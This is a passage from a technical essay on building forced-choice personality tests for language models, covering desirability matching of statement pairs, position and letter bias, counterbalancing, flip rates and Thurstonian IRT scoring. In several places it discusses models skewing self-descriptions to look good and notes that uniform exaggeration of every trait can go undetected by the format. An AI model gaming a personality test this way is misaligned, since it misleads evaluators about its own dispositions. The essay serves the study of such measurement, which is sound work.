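Unlike an equally keyed pair, a mixed pair gives some information about how high a person's traits are, and not only about which is higher. Suppose a question pairs "Respect others" with "Complete tasks successfully". Someone high on both Agreeableness and Conscientiousness may find the choice difficult because both statements fit. Someone low on both may find it just as difficult because neither fits, and the two people can give the same answer. If the second statement is "Shirk my duties" instead, the first person will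 choose "Respect others" and the second may well lean towards shirking. In the simulations described in *Why Forced-Choice and Likert Items Provide the Same Information on Personality*, the correlations between traits stayed intact with mixed sets of statements but were generally too low without them.

The new pair also has an obvious flattering answer, as does nearly any pair that compares the good end of one trait with the bad end of another.

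Okada and colleagues' rule that at least 40 percent of pairs must be mixed seems to avoid this problem. Their inventory has 12 mixed pairs out of 30, exactly the minimum. But all 12 involve Neuroticism, the only one of the five traits whose high end is undesirable. For example, "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure" count as a mixed pair even though both statements describe the desirable end of a trait. If the researchers had measured emotional stability, which is Neuroticism with the sign reversed, "Remain calm under pressure" would have positive keying and none of the pairs would be mixed, even though the questions and answers would be identical.

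So the rule balances the labels but adds little of the information that mixed keying is meant to provide. The inventory has few ways to detect a respondent who moves towards the good end of all five traits at once, as respondents who flatter themselves do on a rating scale.

It would have been hard to do better with such tight matching. Among the 60 statements in the inventory, the lowest rating for the good end of a trait is 6.45 ("Enjoy wild flights of fantasy"), and the highest for the bad end is 4.98 ("Don't talk a lot"). Any pair with one statement from each end would therefore differ by at least 1.47, about eight times the largest gap the researchers accepted. Li and colleagues' tolerance would just about allow such a pair.

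Researchers who build tests for people disagree about whether to give up mixed blocks or some closeness of matching. Escudero and colleagues, citing a 2025 paper by Mengtong Li and colleagues, report that many recommend making 15 to 40 percent of the blocks mixed, even if the matching is slightly worse. Others, including Graña and colleagues in 2025, doubt that mixed blocks are necessary as long as the statements in a block differ in how strongly they reflect their traits.

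Escudero and colleagues simulated 5,000 respondents answering tests assembled from an artificial pool of 320 statements. They measured reliability as the squared correlation between the estimated and true traits, so that 1 would be perfect. With the best method of assembly, these were the results for matched tests:

| Length of test | No mixed pairs | A quarter of pairs mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 pairs | 0.76 | 0.80 |
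| 80 pairs | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Matching the statements for desirability usually lowered the result by less than 0.01. The reduction rose to 0.04 for short tests in which the statements that best measured a trait were also the most desirable. When the researchers used the properties of 286 real statements instead of artificial ones, mixed pairs made almost no difference. The result was 0.71 with mixed pairs and 0.70 without them in a test of 35 pairs, and 0.78 with them and 0.79 without them in a test of 70.

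The simulated respondents all answered according to their traits. None tried to look good, so the simulation shows how much mixed pairs improve the measurement but not how much a respondent who did try could distort it. Language models skew their answers to look good even without being asked to, and that distortion could easily outweigh a gain of 0.04. It seems safer to use few mixed pairs and to examine them separately, to check whether the model simply picks the more desirable statement every time.

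The simulation also suggests that the pairing could easily be improved. The best method was a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters a set of pairs and keeps the versions predicted to give the most reliable scores. Its tests had an average reliability of 0.80, compared with 0.73 for a method that considered only content and desirability. Okada and colleagues' program also ignored how well each statement measures its trait, so it may have missed pairs that were equally well matched and more informative.

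### Ratings for people and tests for AI assistants

The phrase "for an adult person" suits the test that Okada and colleagues ran, because their models were playing invented people, but it works less well when a model describes itself. "Contradict others" scores 3.23, close to "undesirable", but an AI assistant that never contradicts a mistaken user is a bad assistant. "Don't talk a lot" and the tax statement are both neutral in an adult. The first could well be a virtue in a chatbot, but a company that wants its chatbot to stay out of politics would not want it to hold the view in the second. The test pairs these two statements, so a model answering as itself can easily pick the more desirable one, and its choice doesn't measure its Extraversion or Openness.

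Li and colleagues did not specify in their rating prompt whom the statements described. In the test, the models then had to rank the statements by how similar they were to "your nature as an AI". If the models had people in mind when they rated the statements, the statements were matched by how desirable they would be for a person, even though AI models took the test.

Some statements hardly apply to a machine. Okada and colleagues pair "Am easy to satisfy" with "Talk to a lot of different people at parties". A model that answers for itself might choose the first because it doesn't go to parties. This would distort extraversion scores most, since so many extraversion statements are about social occasions. Li and colleagues note that statements such as "insult people" can set off a model's safety training. They repeated the prompt until the model gave a valid ranking, and they acknowledge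 that this may have made the results less authentic.

A researcher who wants to test a model's default self-description could fix most of this by removing the statements that presuppose a body or a social life and collecting new ratings of how desirable each remaining statement is in an AI assistant. Even then, average ratings would hide differences between settings. *Modeling Faking in the Multidimensional Forced-Choice Format* cites an experiment in which people told to fake claimed more Agreeableness when applying for a job as a nurse than as a manager. Desirable traits might differ in a similar way between a coding assistant and a companion chatbot. Okada and colleagues recommend collecting new ratings for each new language, culture or field. Li and colleagues gave their test in six languages but kept the sets of questions the same.

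The choice of raters is another possible weakness. Okada and colleagues tested nine models, including the raters GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Li and colleagues used the same six models as raters and test-takers. If the purpose is to deny a model a flattering option, its own ratings are the best evidence of what it finds flattering. But the pairs may then fit the raters better than other models, which would make the format look more effective than it is on those other models. Matching the statements separately for each model would avoid this, but the models would then take different tests, making their scores harder to compare. Ratings from people, or from models that do not take the test, would at least treat all the tested models alike.

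### Inspecting the finished blocks

Even good ratings of single statements don't guarantee a well-matched block. *Modeling Faking in the Multidimensional Forced-Choice Format* reanalyzes the Master's program experiment by Wetzel and colleagues. Thirty-three psychology students had rated the statements, which the researchers then carefully matched in blocks of three. If the matching had worked perfectly, all six possible orders of the statements in a block would have been about equally common when people faked, but in all 20 blocks some orders were more common than others.

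In one block, people who were faking tended to rank "I like to talk to strangers" first, ahead of "I have difficulty imagining things" and "I worry about things". In another, they agreed on ranking "I love big parties" last. In a third, they favored a single order, with "I tend to be very particular about things" first, "I have a vivid imagination" second and "I stay in the background" third.

There are two likely reasons. People may judge desirability more finely when they see statements side by side than when they rate them one at a time. Also, the students had rated how desirable the statements were in general, while the participants were thinking about what a psychology department would want. Matching still helped, since the seven blocks whose matching the researchers had deliberately spoiled were all easier to fake than the originals. But the paper concludes that test developers should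 match the statements first and then check how people rank them when faking.

This check is much easier to run with a language model than with hundreds of volunteers. A researcher can show the model each pair many times, in both orders, tell it to make the best possible impression, and count how often it chooses each statement. If it chooses "Respect others" over "Remain calm under pressure" nearly every time, the two are not equally desirable to that model, even if their ratings are similar. Okada and colleagues collected answers under this instruction, but they report the results by trait, not by pair.

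The researcher could also ask the model which of the two statements is more desirable, as Thurstone asked people to compare two samples of handwriting. This would avoid the rating scale's ceiling, because a model that gives both statements a 9 can still judge one more desirable. The researcher could then use the statements left out of the first round to rebuild any pairs that fail this check.

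## Presenting the pairs to a model and separating preference from position

Matching statements on desirability removes the most obvious reason for choosing one over the other. A model may have only a weak preference between "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", so a slight tendency to pick the first statement, or the one labeled "A", can determine its choice. A test that doesn't control for this position bias may remove the skew toward flattering answers but end up measuring the statements' positions instead of the model's preferences.

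*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) gives an example from a test of social stereotypes. In one question, a model named Laya had to choose between poor people and rich people. The probability that Laya answered "A" was 0.83 when "A" stood for poor people and 0.84 when it stood for rich people. Anyone who saw only one version would conclude that the model had a strong view about one of the groups.

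### How a small bias decides a close choice

A simple equation shows why close choices are the most vulnerable:

P(first shown) = logistic(d + b), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here d is the model's preference for the statement shown first over the one shown second, and b is the position bias. "Preference" means only a tendency to choose one content over the other. If d and b are both zero, the model picks each statement half the time. When the tester swaps the statements, d changes sign but b stays the same. With a bias of 1 towards the first place, this is how often the model chooses the statement it prefers:

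| Preference | Shown first | Shown second | Mean of both orders | Without any bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 73% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 (weak) | 77% | 31% | 54% | 55% |
| 2 (strong) | 95% | 73% | 84% | 88% |

The strong preference holds in both orders, but the weak one seems to reverse. A tester who used only one order would therefore get a clear result that depended almost entirely on which option came first.

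The effect is stronger at temperature zero, where a model always gives its most probable answer. The first-shown statement then wins whenever the preference is smaller than b, so a preference of 0.2, a preference of 0.9 and no preference at all produce identical answers. Repeating the question doesn't help. At a higher temperature, the tester could estimate the 77 and 31 percent from many repeats and recover the weak preference.

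### Following the place or following the letter

The first option is usually labelled "A", so a model that keeps answering "A" could be responding to either the letter or the position. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes a test in which Phi-3-mini, a small model, was asked what type of energy a radiator gives off. It answered "A" whether that stood for heat, electrical, solar or light. Because "A" was listed first each time, the experiment does not show whether the letter or the position led to the answer.

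Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, which found that the option letters mattered more than the positions. Moving the letters between positions changed little, but removing them spread GPT-3.5's choices on a knowledge test much more evenly across the options. The letter chosen most often also differed between models. On questions whose correct answers were evenly spread over the four letters, LLaMA-30B chose "A" 35 percent of the time and "D" 16 percent, while GPT-3.5 chose "C" most often. These models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

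Separating letter from place takes four versions of each pair:

| Version | Shown first | Shown second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: Respect others | B: Remain calm under pressure |
| 2 | A: Remain calm under pressure | B: Respect others |
| 3 | B: Respect others | A: Remain calm under pressure |
| 4 | B: Remain calm under pressure | A: Respect others |

A model that favors the letter A answers A, A, A, A. One that favors the first position answers A, A, B, B, and one that consistently prefers "Respect others" answers A, B, B, A. A tester who only wants to measure the preference needs only versions 1 and 2, because across them each option appears once with each letter and once in each position. Adding the other two versions shows whether a bias comes from the letter or the position.

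Less familiar labels are another option. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) defines its labels in a two-line legend before each question and swaps their meanings between two versions. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues replaced "A" and "B" with pairs such as "Red" and "Blue" or "1" and "2", and found that the preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hardly changed. This is reassuring about the choice of labels, but it doesn't show that any set is neutral for an untested model.

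### Asking the questions

The tester should show each pair in a fresh session, because Salecha and colleagues found that models describe themselves more favorably when given many questions at once. The tester should also show each pair equally often in each order (counterbalancing).

If the budget covers only a fixed number of answers, asking each pair in both orders should come before repeating either order. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wang and colleagues had models judge which of two responses was better. Compared with repeated sampling at the same total cost, counterbalancing the order raised GPT-4's agreement with the reference judgments from 60.9 to 62.5 percent and ChatGPT's from 55.6 to 58.7 percent. These gains are small, but the reason for them applies generally. In the example above, more repeats in one order would make the estimate of 77 percent more precise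 without moving it closer to 54 percent.

The order of the options could distort scores on the benchmark that Didenko and colleagues built. It measures cultural values with 225 scenarios, each with two defensible options. They gave each scenario to each of 20 models at least 30 times at temperature zero, always with the options in the same order. In 129 of the 141 scenarios that they could classify automatically, the option that counted towards the score came second. A model that tended to choose the second option would therefore score high whatever its values. Repeating the scenarios added little information, because a model nearly always gave the same answer to the same scenario. Treating the repeated answers as independent would have turned 225 observations into 6,750 and understated the margins of error by a factor of about 5.5. Didenko and colleagues acknowledge the problem and plan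 to rerun some models in both orders.

Repeats are more useful at a higher temperature. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question ten times at temperature 1, in both orders. Some companies also report how probable each answer was, which could replace the repeats. But Denney and DiGiuseppe note in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) that Anthropic doesn't provide these probabilities and that OpenAI withholds them for GPT-6 Luna when the model reasons before answering. The probabilities can also be too extreme to be informative. When Luna judged which of two political parties was further to the right, 74 percent of its probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 16 percent for Qwen3.8-27B. Using probabilities also doesn't remove the need to ask each question in both orders. When Luna compared survey answers, its probabilities matched human judgments less well than those of Jev, a rival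 model, but this gap disappeared once the researchers averaged over the two orders.

The tester also has to decide whether to allow ties. A tie option lets a model with no preference give that answer instead of falling back on a favorite place. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) distinguishes four outcomes when a model sees a pair in both orders and may answer "Equal":

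- It chooses the same content both times, which is a consistent preference.
- It answers "Equal" both times, which is a consistent tie.
- It chooses the same place both times, so its preference reverses.
- It answers "Equal" in one order only.

Reporting all four is better than counting every tie as half a vote for each side, because half votes would hide the difference between a stable tie and a reversal. Models differ in how readily they call a tie. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) had models compare chatbot responses. They dropped one model because it called a tie more than half the time, and among the 21 they kept, the share of ties ranged from 0.2 to about 25 percent. Because ties are likely with matched pairs, it seems best to require a choice in the main test and offer "Equal" in a second run as a check.

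Li and colleagues repeated a question until the model gave a valid ranking, and some researchers use software that restricts the model to valid answers. Both methods give complete data but hide the model's refusals. Counting refusals for each pair in each order is more informative. If a model refuses more often in one order, the tester should average the valid answers within each order first and then average the two results. Otherwise, the order with fewer refusals will get too much weight.

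### Estimating the bias instead of averaging it away

Averaging over both orders preserves the direction of a preference but not its size. In the example with a preference of 2, a bias of 1 lowers the average from 88 to 84 percent, and a bias of 3 would lower it to 63 percent. Two models with the same preference could therefore appear to differ a lot, and the one with the stronger position bias would look more moderate.

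Cai and colleagues avoid this by estimating the bias, using the same equation as above with a separate b for each model. For a single pair, the calculation takes two lines. Let p₁ be how often the model chooses a statement when it comes first, p₂ how often when it comes second, and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which undoes the logistic function. Then:

d = [logit(p₁) + logit(p₂)] / 2

b = [logit(p₁) − logit(p₂)] / 2

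The logits of 95 and 73 percent are about 3 and 1, so we recover a preference of 2 and a bias of 1.

With only ten answers per order, p₁ will often be 100 percent, which makes its logit infinite, so in practice the tester has to estimate a single bias from all the pairs together. This assumes the bias is the same for every pair, which is unlikely to be exactly true. In simulations where the bias varied between pairs, Cai and colleagues found that estimating a single bias still recovered the preferences better than ignoring order did.

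A tester can sometimes estimate the bias even if each pair appears in only one order, as long as the pairs form a loop. Suppose the tester shows X before Y, Y before Z and Z before X. The three preferences cancel out around the loop, leaving three times the bias. Each statement in Okada and colleagues' inventory appears in only one pair, so there are no such loops, and the tester needs both orders to separate the bias from the preference for each statement.

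Suppose a model answers a graded pair with 2, which favors the left statement, when "Respect others" is on the left, and with 4, which is neutral, when it is on the right. The model's preference for "Respect others" is half the difference between the two answers, or 1 point. Its position bias is the distance from neutral to the average of the two answers, which is 3, so the bias is 1 point toward the left.

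### How much the problem varies

A common measure is the flip rate, the share of questions on which the model's answer changes when the options swap places. On a choice between two options, random guessing would give a flip rate of 50 percent. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* reports flip rates for four models that compared summaries without a tie option, and *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* reports them for the stereotype questions, as ranges over eleven categories:

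| Task | Model | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing summaries | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53% |
| Comparing summaries | GPT-OSS-120b | 24% |
| Stereotype questions | Laya | 22–33% |
| Stereotype questions | Clef | 5.4–9.5% |
| Stereotype questions | gpt-oss-20B | 2.5–6.4% |
| Stereotype questions | Jev | 0.1–2.1% |
| Stereotype questions | Von | 0% |

Von never flips because its design makes it insensitive to the order of the options. How often a model flips seems to depend on the task as well as the model, since gpt-oss-20B flipped far less often on stereotypes than the larger gpt-oss model did on summaries.

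The direction of the position bias also varies by model. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight models compared versions of chatbot responses with advertising. Most leaned towards the second version, Llama-4-Maverick leaned towards the first, and only GPT-5.4 showed no clear lean in either condition. The answer format can matter too. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order effects, but they reached 23 percentage points for gpt-5-mini when it had to answer yes or no.

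The overall share of first-place choices can hide position bias that flip rates would reveal. In *PerSo* (2026), 12 of 15 models chose the first of two options between 45 and 58 percent of the time, but a model that favors the first place on some questions and the second on others would also come out near 50 percent. Pooling models can hide biases in the same way. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models dilemmas with ten options in balanced orders and called the remaining position bias negligible. For some groups of answers, though, nearly 16 percent of choices went to the first place, compared with the 10 percent expected by chance, and opposite biases in different models could have partly canceled out.

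None of these studies used personality statements matched for desirability. They show that a tester cannot assume a low flip rate, even for a recent model, and has to measure it on the pairs in the test.

### Whether an order effect means indifference

Researchers disagree about what it means when a model chooses "A" in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues interpret it as expressing indifference when the question allows no tie. To work out what models value, they had 23 models choose between outcomes such as receiving a pet parrot. When neither outcome was clearly preferred, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B".

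In one example, GPT-4o chose "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car. When the researchers raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car. So the model was responding to the content, and order determined its choice only when the options were close in value. The researchers also fitted a statistical model of each AI model's preferences and used it to predict choices they had held back. The predictions were markedly better when the researchers averaged over both orders, which counts choosing "A" both times as a 50–50 split between the options.

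Two later studies also suggest that order works as a tie-breaker. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found position bias mainly where the two options had similar value to the model. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) gave models questions with 20 options and identified each model's three favorites by asking about every option separately. When reordering the options changed a model's answer, one or both of the two answers were among its favorites at least 90 percent of the time.

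But the better predictions don't show that "always A" expresses indifference. Averaging removes a constant position bias whatever its cause, so it would improve the predictions even if the bias had nothing to do with indifference. The car example also fits the equation above, in which order decides whenever the preference is smaller than b. GPT-4o may have slightly preferred the car to $3,000 even though its answers didn't show it. Missing such a small preference hardly matters when studying large differences in value. But in a test made of matched pairs, small preferences may be most of what there is to measure, and recording them all as 50–50 would lose them.

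*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) describes a more serious problem with averaging the two orders, which is that it hides the position bias it was supposed to correct. A model that always answers "A" regardless of content picks each option 50 percent of the time, just like a neutral model. The tester can guard against this by reporting the two orders separately and by adding a few lopsided pairs, such as "Respect others" and "Get back at others". A model that answers "A" in both orders on these pairs is not responding to the content.

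Correcting for position can leave little evidence of a preference. In 2023 Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner gave survey questions to language models and, according to Didenko and colleagues, found a preference for "A" across 43 of them. After the researchers adjusted for order and labels, the answers were close to uniformly random. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* interprets this to mean that much of the apparent difference between the models was position bias.

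The two results are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues tested later models on outcomes that often differed greatly in value, and the preferences that remained after averaging could predict further choices, while little in the survey answers could. A matched test of a model's default self-description may give results more like the survey's, because the options in each pair are chosen to be similar in desirability and the model may have no settled view of itself. A prompt that assigns a strong personality should produce larger preferences and reduce the effect of position.

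### Response bias on rating scales and in choice tasks

Rating scales have a comparable problem. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a Big Five questionnaire of 300 statements, each rated from 1 to 5. People who give high ratings to the positively keyed statements for a trait, such as "I worry about things" for Neuroticism, usually give low ratings to the negatively keyed ones, such as "I keep my cool". Across nearly 21,000 people, the correlation between the average ratings of the two kinds of statement ranged from −0.69 to −0.82, depending on the trait. Across the models, it ranged from +0.61 to +0.81, meaning that models that rated one kind higher also tended to rate the opposite kind higher.

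The researchers call this a directional response bias, a tendency towards one end of the scale whatever the statement. The share of variation between respondents that comes from the bias is (1 + r) / 2, where r is the correlation. This is 81 to 90 percent for the models and 9 to 16 percent for people. Five models gave the same number to every statement, but without them the correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, but still more biased than people on some traits.

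These percentages describe differences between models, not the share of any one model's answers that is wrong. They are also a poor measure of self-flattery. As Meyer and colleagues point out, flattering answers depend on what a statement says, so their method counts them as a trait. If all 56 models flattered themselves equally, their self-flattery would not add to the variation between them.

Forced choice prevents a model from agreeing with everything, but a preference for one position or label can still bias its answers. The 29 measures used by Meyer and colleagues included choice tasks about risk, such as lotteries with a safe and a risky option. If the risky option is sometimes "A" and sometimes "B", a model that prefers risk has to switch letters, while one with a position bias doesn't. Across all 29 measures, the models' answers looked less consistent the more evenly the measure was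 balanced in this way. On balanced measures, consistency fell to about zero, and on one choice task the usual reliability coefficient was −0.52, where 1 would be perfect.

This is a reason for caution about choice formats, but it doesn't measure position bias in them. The figure of 81 to 90 percent comes only from the rating-scale questionnaire. The models saw the lotteries in a fixed order, whereas people saw them in random order. In another choice task, the order of the options depended on whether the gamble involved gains or losses, so a model that always chose the same position could give the same answers as one that avoids risk with gains and seeks it with losses, as people often do. None of the tasks used statements matched for desirability.

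### What a consistency of 0.93 means

Li and colleagues checked for order effects in their personality test for language models. They showed each block of three statements in all six orders, at temperature zero, and calculated a consistency index. For each pair of statements in a block, they counted the orders in which the model ranked the first above the second and the orders in which it did the opposite, then divided the larger count by 6. The index is the average of these fractions over all pairs and blocks. If the model ranks "Respect others" above "Remain calm under pressure" in five of the six orders, that pair contributes 5/6, or 0.83.

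The six models scored between 0.784 and 0.928 on an index that cannot fall below 0.5. Li and colleagues do not report what a model without any preferences would score, but we can calculate it from their formula. A model that always ranks the statements in the order shown puts each one above the other three times out of six, which gives exactly 0.5. A model that ranks at random scores about 0.66, because the expected value of the larger count in six coin flips is 252/64, or 3.94.

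The same formula gives a rough idea of how many comparisons could lack a stable preference. The last two columns below assume that a model is perfectly consistent on some comparisons and has no preference on the others:

| Model | Consistency index | Share decided by position, if position explains all inconsistency | Share decided at random, if chance explains all inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
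| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.928 | 14% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 0.923 | 15% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.901 | 20% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.858 | 28% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.824 | 35% | 51% |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.784 | 43% | 63% |

Position is the more plausible explanation, because there is little randomness at temperature zero. On that assumption, the best models had a stable ranking for about six in seven comparisons, and GLM-4-9B for little more than half. These are good results for the larger models, but a ranking can be stable without being honest. A model that always ranked the most desirable statement first would score 1, and this is possible because the desirability ratings within a block differ by up to two points.

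Li and colleagues also report a consistency index for their rating-scale test, which is lower than the forced-choice index for every model except GLM-4-9B. GPT-4o, for example, has 0.733 on the rating scale and 0.923 with forced choice. But the rating-scale index measures something different. It is based on the gap between a model's average score on the positively keyed statements for a trait and its average reversed score on the negatively keyed ones, and it equals 1 minus a seventh of that gap. A model that rated every statement 4 would score a perfect 1, and one that rated every statement 7 would score 0.14. Llama 3.1 8B's 0.333 corresponds to an average gap of 4.7 points on a seven-point scale, the kind of inconsistency that Meyer and colleagues describe.

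The forced-choice index measures whether answers stay the same when the order changes, while the rating index measures whether opposite statements get opposite ratings, so the gap between 0.733 and 0.923 does not show that forced choice made GPT-4o more consistent. For a fair comparison, a researcher could ask for the ratings six times with the answer options in different orders, note which statement in each pair got the higher rating each time, and apply the forced-choice formula to the results.

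## Scoring the choices

With a rating scale, the tester can average a respondent's answers for each trait. Choices are harder to score because each one depends on two statements that usually measure different traits.

### Why counting gives relative scores

The simplest method is to count. In a block of three statements, the respondent's first choice earns 2 points for its trait, the second earns 1 and the third earns 0. Suppose Ann and Ben rank three statements, and we happen to know how well each one fits them on a scale from 1 to 7:

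| Statement | Trait | Fit for Ann | Fit for Ben | Points for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a good word for everyone | Agreeableness | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Get chores done right away | Conscientiousness | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Make friends easily | Extraversion | 5 | 1 | 0 |

All three statements fit Ann much better than Ben, but both rank them in the same order and get the same points. After four such blocks, each has 8 points for Agreeableness, 4 for Conscientiousness and none for Extraversion. The total is 12 for every respondent, because each block is worth 3 points. These scores are ipsative. They show that Ann is more agreeable than she is sociable, but not that she is more agreeable than Ben. Researchers need normative scores to compare people or AI models.

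The fixed total also distorts any statistics based on the scores. *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2012) explains that if k traits vary equally, the average correlation between their scores must be −1/(k − 1), whatever the respondents are like. This is −0.5 for three traits and −0.25 for five. The scores' covariances with any outside measure must also add up to zero, so if some traits predict success, others will appear to predict failure. In the paper's data on 219 call-center operators, counted scores for being flexible and persuasive correlated negatively with bonuses (−0.21 and −0.14). When the same people rated the statements one at a time, every significant correlation with the bonus was positive.

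Counting would have the same effect in the test by Okada and colleagues if we replaced Neuroticism with its opposite, emotional stability. Leaning towards "Respect others" over "Remain calm under pressure" would raise Agreeableness and lower emotional stability by the same amount. Leaning towards "Shirk my duties" over "Get back at others" would lower Conscientiousness and raise Agreeableness by the same amount. Every respondent's scores on the five traits would therefore add up to zero.

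### From hidden utilities to answers

Okada and colleagues therefore use Thurstonian item response theory (IRT), which Brown and Maydeu-Olivares introduced in 2011. IRT infers hidden traits from the probability of each answer, and the Thurstonian form combines this with Thurstone's idea of comparing fluctuating impressions. Okada and colleagues' version for graded pairs has three steps.

It begins with a hidden utility for each statement, which represents how well the statement fits the respondent:

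μ = a × θ

θ is the respondent's level on the trait, where 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. The discrimination a is how strongly the statement reflects the trait, and it is negative for negatively keyed statements. Suppose a respondent has an Agreeableness of 1 and a Neuroticism of −0.5. If "Respect others" has a discrimination of 1 on Agreeableness, its utility is 1. If "Remain calm under pressure" has a discrimination of −1 on Neuroticism, its utility is 0.5.

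The choice depends only on the difference between the utilities:

η = (μ_right − μ_left) / √2

With "Respect others" on the left, η is −0.35, which slightly favors the left option. Dividing by √2 keeps η on a similar scale to a single utility, because the difference between two independent utilities has twice the variance of either one. The same factor, 1.4142, appears in Thurstone's law.

Six thresholds, κ₁ to κ₆, then divide the scale into the seven possible answers:

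P(answer is k or higher) = logistic(η − κₖ₋₁), for k = 2 to 7

Suppose the thresholds are −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The probability of answering 4 or higher is logistic(−0.35 + 0.5), or 54 percent, and the probability of 5 or higher is logistic(−0.35 − 0.5), or 30 percent. So the respondent leans towards "Respect others" 46 percent of the time, answers "about the same" 24 percent of the time and leans towards "Remain calm under pressure" 30 percent of the time. Each pair has its own thresholds, which account for one statement being more popular than the other with respondents in general. A choice without grades needs one threshold instead of six.

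Scoring reverses this process to find the trait levels that best explain a respondent's answers. A single pair can't tell apart a very agreeable, fairly calm person and a moderately agreeable, rather nervous one. But each trait appears in 12 pairs, three with each of the other four traits, so the estimate of each trait constrains the others.

For the rating scale, Okada and colleagues use the same equations with the utility of a single statement in place of η.

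### What the fitted model assumes

The discriminations, thresholds and trait levels are all unknown at the start, and the answers alone can't determine them. Doubling every trait level and halving every discrimination, for example, would predict exactly the same answers. Okada and colleagues settle this with priors, which are assumptions about plausible values before seeing the data:

| Unknown | Prior | What it does |
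|---|---|---|
| Trait levels | Normal, mean 0, variance 1, traits uncorrelated | Fixes the zero point and the unit of each trait |
| Size of each discrimination | Positive half of a normal curve with standard deviation 0.5 | Leaves the direction to the keying and favors modest values |
| Thresholds | Normal, standard deviation 1.5, in increasing order | Keeps the seven answers in order and within a plausible range |

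Each format has one statistical model, fitted to 900 completed questionnaires (nine AI models, 50 personas and two instructions). Sharing the discriminations and thresholds puts all the scores on the same scale, so GPT-5 can be compared with Claude Opus 4.5, and honest answers with faked ones. But this assumes that a statement works the same way for every AI model and under both instructions. If the instruction to fake makes one statement more attractive to every persona, the shared thresholds can't adjust, so the effect will appear in the scores as a change in traits.

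The equations also have no term for position bias. If one AI model favors the left side and another the right, the shared thresholds can't fit both, and some of the bias will end up in the trait scores. Okada and colleagues randomized which statement appeared on the left, so much of the bias should cancel over the 12 pairs for each trait. A separate bias term for each AI model, like the one Cai and colleagues used for comparing chatbot responses, would account for it more directly.

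### Whether the scores are really normative

Okada and colleagues justify this scoring on the grounds that it gives normative scores, citing Brown and Maydeu-Olivares. The evidence from people is fairly good for the test in question. It measures 16 work-related traits with 32 blocks of four statements, all with positive keying. The 610 people in the main sample rated every statement in a block and then picked the ones most and least like them, so Brown and Maydeu-Olivares could compare the methods on the same people:

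| Result | Counted choices | Choices scored with IRT | Ratings scored with IRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest average over a person's 16 traits | −0.13 to 0.12 | −1.22 to 1.03 | −1.26 to 1.49 |
| Average correlation between traits | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

IRT scoring allowed people to be high or low on most traits at once, which counting did not. It also removed the negative correlations with the operators' bonuses. But the average correlation between traits was still only a little over half of that from the ratings, which suggests that the scores remained partly ipsative. IRT scoring also brought the order of people on each trait only slightly closer to their order on the rating scale, with a median correlation between formats of 0.70, compared with 0.68 for simple sums.

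Bürkner, Schulte and Holling (2019), in *On the Statistical and Practical Limitations of Thurstonian IRT Models*, conclude that the model doesn't always produce normative scores. Whether it does depends on the number of traits, how they correlate and, above all, how the items are keyed.

### Why a uniform shift disappears

Suppose a respondent who wants to look good claims to be higher on every desirable trait by the same amount, c. If we use emotional stability instead of Neuroticism, a pair's η changes by

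c × (a_right − a_left) / √2

If the two discriminations are equal, the change is zero, however large c is. Here is what happens to η when every trait rises by one standard deviation, using made-up discriminations:

| Question | Discriminations | Change in η |
|---|---|---|
| "Respect others", rated alone | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| "Respect others" / "Remain calm under pressure" | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0 |
| The same pair with unequal discriminations | 1.0 and 0.8 | −0.14 |
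| "Respect others" / "Shirk my duties" | 1.0 and −0.8 | −1.27 |

Only the last pair has opposite keying, and it shows the shift clearly. Once emotional stability replaces Neuroticism, the inventory by Okada and colleagues has no such pairs. The 14 pairs of undesirable statements behave the same way, because a rise in every trait makes both statements fit less well. The test therefore measures almost nothing about a respondent's overall level, which affects the answers only through differences in discrimination. Graded answers don't help, because they also depend only on the difference between the utilities.

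A small difference between honest and fake-good scores may mean that the respondent was unable to fake, or that it exaggerated every virtue equally without the test detecting it.

If a respondent exaggerates some traits more than others, the test shows only how much each exaggeration differs from the average. Suppose a model exaggerates its conscientiousness and emotional stability by 2, its agreeableness and extraversion by 1, and its openness by 0.5, for an average of 1.3. Conscientiousness and emotional stability will seem to rise by 0.7, agreeableness and extraversion to fall by 0.3, and openness to fall by 0.8. These apparent changes average zero, even though the model exaggerated all five traits.

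The format can still protect the rest of the profile from faking. If the wish to look good adds the same amount to the utility of both statements, the difference between them stays what it would be under honest answering, and the tester can find out whether the respondent is more agreeable than calm. Desirability matching is meant to make the added amounts equal. Faking can't distort the overall level, because the tester can't recover it from the choices even when the respondent is honest.

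### How much the differences can show

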